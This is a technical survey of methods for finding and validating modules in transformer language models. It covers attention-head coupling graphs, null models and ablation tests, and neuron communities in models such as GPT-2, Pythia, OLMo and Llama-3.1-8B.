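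Each part belongs to a single matrix, so the result shows sharing between the six heads of one layer, not across the whole model. But most query and key parts had some weight in every head of that layer. If functions are spread across heads like this, dividing a graph of heads into modules could fail even if the model has modules made of smaller parts.

The decomposition also does not fully replace the model. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.72 with all the learned parts active, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the parts that the method marked as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to cluster parts into larger components but rarely used it, so their results do not show whether the parts form modules.

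It is also unclear how well the method works in larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They showed a language model several texts in which one part was active, plus one text from a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model was right 20 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing, compared with 62 percent for parts found by their own method. They developed a competing method, but their result is still a reason not to generalize from a four-layer model.

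Cao and colleagues tie each part to a feature of the activations. To measure the connection between two parts, they use

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g_2\, e_1\right]\,\langle u_1, v_2\rangle$$

where $u_1$ is what the first part writes, $v_2$ is what the second part reads, $e_1$ is how strongly the first part is active and $g_2$ indicates whether the second part is in use. If the two parts are never active together, the score is zero, however well their directions match. This would remove many interference connections from a graph. When they applied the method to the name-completion task, they found a connection from head 3.0 to head 8.6, two of the heads that Merullo and colleagues had studied.

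### An experiment that would test for hidden modules

None of these studies subtracts a shared component from a language model's weights and then measures how cleanly the remainder divides into blocks. Wang's map of GPT-2 small already provides most of what such an experiment needs:

1. Compute the strongest directions in the pooled weights of all the heads, after folding in the normalization gains. For each direction, calculate the participation ratio over heads, separately for reading and writing, and keep only the directions that most heads use in both ways.
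2. Project out the first $K$ of these directions from every head, with $K$ ranging from 0 to about 20. Divide by the new norms and recompute $C^2$ for every pair. The chance level is now $1/(768-K)$.
3. Subtract the chance level, keep the signs, and look for communities at each value of $K$.
4. Repeat the procedure with $K$ random directions, and again with $K$ strong directions that only a few heads use.

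The most important comparison is with removing strong but unshared directions. If that makes the blocks just as clear, the improvement comes from deleting strong components in general, not from uncovering something that a shared component had hidden.

If a shared component hides modules, removing it should lower the coupling between groups much more than the coupling within them, and the same groups should appear over a range of $K$. The five induction heads, which Wang always found in one community, provide a further check. If removing the shared component separates them, it was part of the reason they were grouped together.

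Pythia-2.8B after 1,000 training steps may be a better model to examine than GPT-2 small, because none of its key-composition pairs were below chance yet, while many of GPT-2 small's head pairs already are. One could project out the shared directions at that checkpoint and compare the resulting groups with those in the finished model. A close match would suggest that the modules already existed but were obscured by the shared component. If the early remainder has no such groups, they probably formed later in training.

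## Checking that the groups found are real

A block pattern in the remainder could result from the subtraction, the search algorithm or chance. Researchers can rule these out with a series of checks, starting with ones that need only the weights and ending with experiments on the running model.

### Searching matrices without modules

An algorithm that looks for groups will nearly always return some. For example, *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the MLP neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into $K$ modules, each a set of neurons paired with a set of texts. Every neuron must belong to exactly one module. The algorithm maximizes the average activation inside modules, multiplied by a score that rewards balanced sizes. It would therefore return $K$ modules even for a model that has none.

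The average activation would be positive even if the activations were noise. Suppose 1,000 texts are split into ten equal groups and each neuron's standardized activations are random. A neuron's average over 100 texts then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and assigning the neuron to the best of the ten groups gives it an average of about 0.15. With 20 groups, this rises to 0.26. In Qwen2.5-3B, Yu and colleagues' score rose from 0.78 with ten modules to 1.11 with twenty, but this kind of rise isn't evidence of modules because noise also produces it. They also report that their modules capture more meaningful topics than those of other clustering methods and do better in downstream tasks, which is more informative. Running the algorithm on shuffled activations would show how much of the score comes from noise.

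Wang's graph of attention heads still lacks a null model. To build one, we pick two links, A–B and C–D, where B and D are in the same layer, and replace them with A–D and C–B. Many such swaps scramble any communities but preserve how many links each head has and how many layers the links span. If Louvain also finds a modularity of 0.28 in the rewired graphs, the five communities in GPT-2 small may be a false positive.

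Swapping links starts from the finished graph, so it doesn't test the subtraction. To test the whole procedure, we can give every head random directions while keeping its singular values and its weight on the shared direction, then subtract that direction and search for groups. If we try 21 values of $K$, the number of components to remove, and there are no real groups, the chance that at least one value passes a 5 percent test would be 66 percent if the tests were independent. The chance is lower for overlapping tests, but still above 5 percent. We should therefore try the same values of $K$ on each random matrix and compare the best real result with the best result from each.

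### Changing the seed or the number of components

The next check is whether the groups survive small changes to the analysis. A common measure of agreement between two groupings is the adjusted Rand index,

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - \mathbb{E}[R]}{1-\mathbb{E}[R]}$$

where $R$ is the share of pairs of units that both groupings put together or both keep apart, and $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the value expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

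A false positive may appear with only one random seed, or only when we remove exactly seven components but not six or eight. A real module may also disappear once we remove its own component, so its absence at a large $K$ isn't evidence that it is a false positive.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) includes a test of this kind on the image-processing parts of several models. Its method selects attention heads using learned dictionaries of features, so the researchers retrained the dictionaries with different seeds. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the head rankings correlated at 0.989 or higher. In InternVL, the overlap between two selections (the number of heads in both, divided by the number in either) fell from 1 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest. Two sets of 30 heads with an overlap of 0.25 would share only 12. Suppressing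 the selected heads also had no effect in InternVL. The paper takes this to mean that there was no localized circuit, although the method may have missed one.

Finding the same group of heads with every seed isn't enough to show that the group is a module, because heads that merely use the shared direction heavily could also form the same group each time.

### Comparing separately trained models

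If training reliably produces a module, it should reappear when we train the model again from a different random start. But head 5 in one model has no particular relation to head 5 in another, so we have to match the heads first. Matching can create false agreement, because if both models have three heads of a given group in every layer, we can always reorder the heads so that the groups match perfectly. We therefore have to match heads using information other than their groups, such as which tokens they attend to.

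The shared component could also make groups found in different models agree even when they aren't real modules. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that the residual stream is much more stable across training runs than the heads are. Two models might therefore yield similar groups because their heads use similar shared directions, or because heads in the same layers tend to couple. A null model that preserves layers and hubs also helps account for these effects.

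Disagreement between runs is also hard to interpret. Heads in the middle layers varied most between runs, and the variation was greater in deeper models. Unstable heads may still be important, since the paper found that those in later layers had more influence within their layer. Training with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, made the heads more stable. A module might therefore fail to reappear because of how the models were trained. Two runs could also divide the same work among different heads.

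### Removing a group and comparing it with random groups

A group that passes these checks may still have no function. Testing for a function requires removing the group from the running model and comparing the damage with the damage from removing other units. The comparison units should come from the same layers, have similar output sizes and include any unit already known to be essential, such as the induction heads in Wang's test. Otherwise, any set of early heads, or any set that includes the essential unit, could be mistaken for a functional group.

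One random set of heads is not enough for a reliable comparison. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), the intact Pythia 1B scored 4.05 percent on a test of induction, the copying behavior described earlier. Removing one random set of heads raised the score to 36.05 percent, while removing each of eight other random sets gave scores from 0.65 to 28.3 percent, with an average of 8.02 percent. The paper found no consistent reason for the outlying result and recommends using at least five random sets when an effect is large or in an unexpected direction.

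It is better to compare a group with more random sets, because a random group is then less likely to do more damage than all of them. That chance is one in six with five sets and one in twenty with nineteen, the number that Hod and colleagues used for image classifiers.

### Head groups that pass and fail

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, applied this test to groups of heads that tend to be active together. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight of every head at one position. A head counted as on ($s_i = +1$) if this weight was above the head's own median, and off ($s_i = -1$) otherwise. Xu then fitted an Ising model, which gives each pair of heads a coupling $J_{ij}$ such that

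$$\log\frac{P(s_i=+1)}{P(s_i=-1)} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}s_j$$

where $h_i$ is the head's own tendency to be on. Spectral clustering of the absolute couplings produced the groups. Xu chose the number of clusters that best matched an existing classification of the heads, so the search was not entirely independent of known functions.

Heads can be active together without working together. Suppose some property is present in half of the texts, and each of two heads tracks it 90 percent of the time, being active when it is present and inactive when it is absent. The heads will be in the same state in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82$ percent of texts even if neither affects the other. Xu notes that such a common cause could be a shared input or a bias towards certain positions. The heads might also add similar signals that the rest of the model cancels. The Ising model can discount connections that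 run through other heads, but it has no variable for a cause outside the heads, which could be a shared component of the residual stream.

Xu tested groups from two ordinary models and from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many MLPs. Xu used the synthetic texts to test induction. Each test compared zeroing the group's outputs with zeroing those of five random sets of heads.

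| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Change in loss with random heads | Change in score of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural (selected texts) | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |

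Xu counts the first four as passes, but considers the Pythia result on synthetic text a weak one. The synthetic results are hard to interpret because neither model could do the task. OLMo predicted the right token 1 percent of the time, and its loss was 9.5, not far below the 10.8 that uniform guessing would give.

The OLMo result on natural text is the strongest. Removing the group cut accuracy from 27.8 to 10.4 percent, while removing any of the random sets slightly lowered the loss. But all ten heads in the group are in the first two layers, and Xu's general protocol draws random heads from the whole model, so the test doesn't rule out that removing other early heads would have done as much damage.

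For Pythia on natural text, Xu emphasizes the large drop in the correct token's score, which was 52.5 standard deviations from the average for random sets. This number exaggerates the effect, because lowering every token's score by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. The loss barely changed, so the other tokens' scores must have fallen by nearly as much overall. The drop in accuracy from 27.9 to 21.1 percent is better evidence that the group matters.

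In OLMoE, clustering on natural text at first failed to recover the known classes of heads (ARI 0.006). Xu suspected that different texts used different experts and that pooling the texts hid the groups. Dividing the texts into four sets by which experts they used raised the best ARI to 0.191. Taking the best of four sets would raise the score by chance too, so Xu repeated the procedure with ten random divisions. Their best scores averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151, which put 0.191 about three standard deviations above the average.

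But removing the group that Xu selected from this set lowered the loss, by 0.65 on the texts where the group had appeared and by 1.25 on the others. Removing random sets also lowered it, but by much less. If the group did useful computation on the texts where it appeared, removing it should have raised the loss there. Xu also counts the fall in the correct token's score as a change in the wrong direction, although by the paper's own criteria a fall means damage. So only the loss result is evidence that the group failed the test, and loss is the better measure here anyway.

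The group was not an ideal candidate, since it covered eight layers and only two of its 22 heads had a known class. The result is still a clear example of a pattern that passed a careful statistical test but failed the causal one. Xu zeroed the heads, so the test would be worth repeating with each head replaced by its average instead.

Xu also found that a head's attention pattern can be misleading about its function. In OLMo, the heads that would later attend to the first token hardly did so after 1,000 training steps, but removing them already lowered accuracy far more than removing random heads did. In Pythia, the heads that attend to the previous token had a sharp pattern after 512 steps, but removing them did no harm.

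### Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups among the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. Their graph depends on how the neurons affect predictions, not on the weights alone. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated the influence of neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token as

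$$a_{\ell j} = \left|h_{\ell j}\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_{\ell j}}\right|$$

where $h_{\ell j}$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat y$ the token the model considers most likely. They kept the five most influential neurons in each of the first 30 layers and counted how often each pair appeared together.

Neurons that are often influential will frequently appear together by chance. Shilov and colleagues therefore measured how far each pair's count of joint appearances exceeded the number expected from the two neurons' frequencies, much as Newman's null model subtracts the weight expected from degrees. They kept a pair as an edge if its count was at least eight standard deviations above chance. If two neurons each appear in 1 percent of the prompts, we expect about 1,000 joint appearances, with a standard deviation of about 32, so an edge requires roughly 1,250.

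The Leiden algorithm, a successor to Louvain, then divided the graph at six levels of detail. Shilov and colleagues removed 17 "always-on" neurons from these groups. Each of these neurons had been among the most influential in more than 20 percent of prompts. They tested the remaining groups of up to 128 neurons on new prompts, measuring the change in predicted probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities don't change and larger the more they do.

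| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

Checking layer necessity prevents a false positive in the sufficiency test. If the model hardly used the MLP neurons in those layers, almost any group would pass.

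At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3 percent of the prompts. The share fell to 8.7 percent when a single community had to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3 percent for at least twelve. With thousands of communities and many sets of layers to try, some would pass by luck. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the communities' sizes and layers and how often each neuron appeared. In a smaller experiment, the real communities covered 9.9 percent of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9 percent, so chance accounts for a noticeable part of the coverage but not most of it.

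The test results are good evidence that some small groups of neurons perform specific functions, including addition, closing parentheses and copying a name from earlier in the text. They are weaker evidence that the whole model divides into modules. The tests left all the attention heads and the other layers intact, and about 90 percent of prompts had no successful community. The search also covered only the last token of each prompt, so it would have missed groups that work across several positions.

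### A module that works alongside a shared part

One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction was "essential", at 75 percent probability. Without the six neurons, its top prediction was "crucial", at 33 percent.

Shilov and colleagues tested these six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing them caused a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. They then zeroed nearly all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, sparing only the six and another four that are always on. The median divergence was 0.053, compared with 3.15 when they spared only the four always-on neurons.

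The four always-on neurons are therefore not enough by themselves, and the six add what is missing. But every sufficiency test kept the four, so these tests can't show whether the six need them. Keeping only the six would show this. Replacing the four with their average activations would then help show whether they provide a constant, like a massive activation, or something that depends on the text.

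A module can be distinct in a graph even if it depends on a part that many other modules also use. In the search described in the previous section, we may therefore subtract the shared component from the graph, but we should keep it in the running model when testing a group. If we delete it from the model too, a real module might fail the test only because we removed something it depends on.

The six neurons also partly substitute for one another. On prompts where the community had passed the tests, the divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 after removing any one neuron, but reached 2.20 after removing three particular neurons. Testing units one at a time would have missed this community, just as Wang's helper head seemed unimportant when removed by itself. A community that copies text was less redundant, and removing a single neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

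### Skills that do not stay in one place

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for larger divisions in Llama 2 and two related models. They linked skills to the datasets that require them, and used pruning to link datasets to the parts of the model that matter for them. They then used the Louvain algorithm to group the parts by the skills they shared.

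Each group had a distinct mix of skills, but the skills did not cluster by conventional categories such as memory, language and social cognition. To test whether the groups were specialized, Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned only the group associated with a set of skills. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning an equally large random set of parts, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole model worked best.

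These results are evidence against strong localization, in which each broad skill has its own part of the model. They are weaker evidence against small modules, since a skill such as memory could use hundreds of them. Fine-tuning also shows where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where the model already performs it. For example, BERT could learn tasks without outlier dimensions that the trained model relied on.

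### Models trained without outliers or sinks

If dominant components hide modules, the modules should be easier to see in a model trained without those components. Such models exist, and some perform as well as ordinary ones or better.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens while preventing outliers from forming. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that does not favor particular coordinates, used a version of RMSNorm with a single learned scale, and added a learned projection of the embeddings. The excess kurtosis of the activations was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. After compression to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The method added only 2 percent overhead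 to training.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, instead added a gate that can turn down the output of each head. If $Y$ is the output and $X$ the normalized stream at the current token, the gated output is

$$Y' = Y\odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(XW_\theta)$$

where $W_\theta$ contains learned weights and each sigmoid value lies between 0 and 1. They compared several versions in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters.

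| Gate | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| On each head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| On the output, with the same gate for all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the values | 125 | 29.7% | 5.82 |

The gate on the values removed most of the massive activation but left much of the attention sink. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks do not require massive activations, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' experiments with other kinds of normalization. One could build a coupling graph for each version of the model and see whether the groups become clearer when the massive activations shrink, when the sink disappears, or in neither case.

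These two studies mainly report kurtosis, attention, activation sizes and performance, none of which measures modularity. A model with low kurtosis could still have a shared direction, because Muon might spread a strong direction over all the coordinates instead of preventing it, much as the rotation did in Elhage and colleagues' model. We would have to measure the strongest directions in the pooled weights of Park and colleagues' model, and how many heads use them, before treating that model as a comparison without a shared component.

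### Models trained to be sparse or separated

Other researchers change the training so that a model's parts have fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are exactly zero, by setting all but the largest entries of every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

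The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so each circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

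But Gao and colleagues measure circuit size, not modularity, and a small circuit is not always a module. One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine. A method that looks for groups with few outside connections might therefore miss it.

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) builds separation into the architecture. Attention writes to one part of the residual stream and the MLPs write to another. In the strictest version, the matrices that carry content are block-diagonal, so each head has its own channel, although queries and keys can still read the whole stream. This version raised the loss of a small model by 7.9 percent. A version with ordinary MLPs, in which heads exchange information through a single number per pair,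 raised it by only 2.5 percent. In a separate comparison, models with more heads had more distinct attention patterns, which Kerce and Fox use as their measure of specialization, though it is not a modularity score.

The strict Dual-Stream model would have its blocks even with random weights, so finding them reveals nothing about what training produces. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of sparsity that the training procedure enforces. Models with these constraints perform worse, which suggests that ordinary models benefit from some of the connections the constraints forbid. Gao and colleagues have begun to link their sparse models to existing dense ones by learning to translate between the activations of the two, but they describe the results as preliminary. Without such a link, we cannot rule out that an ordinary model performs the same task through a very different arrangement of units.

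Models with known blocks are still useful for testing the search. In the strict Dual-Stream model, the connections heads use to pass content form one block per channel. One could shuffle its heads, rotate its residual stream, add a shared direction of known strength to the weights, and run the full procedure. If the subtraction fails to recover these blocks, finding none in GPT-2 small would be poor evidence that it has no modules.
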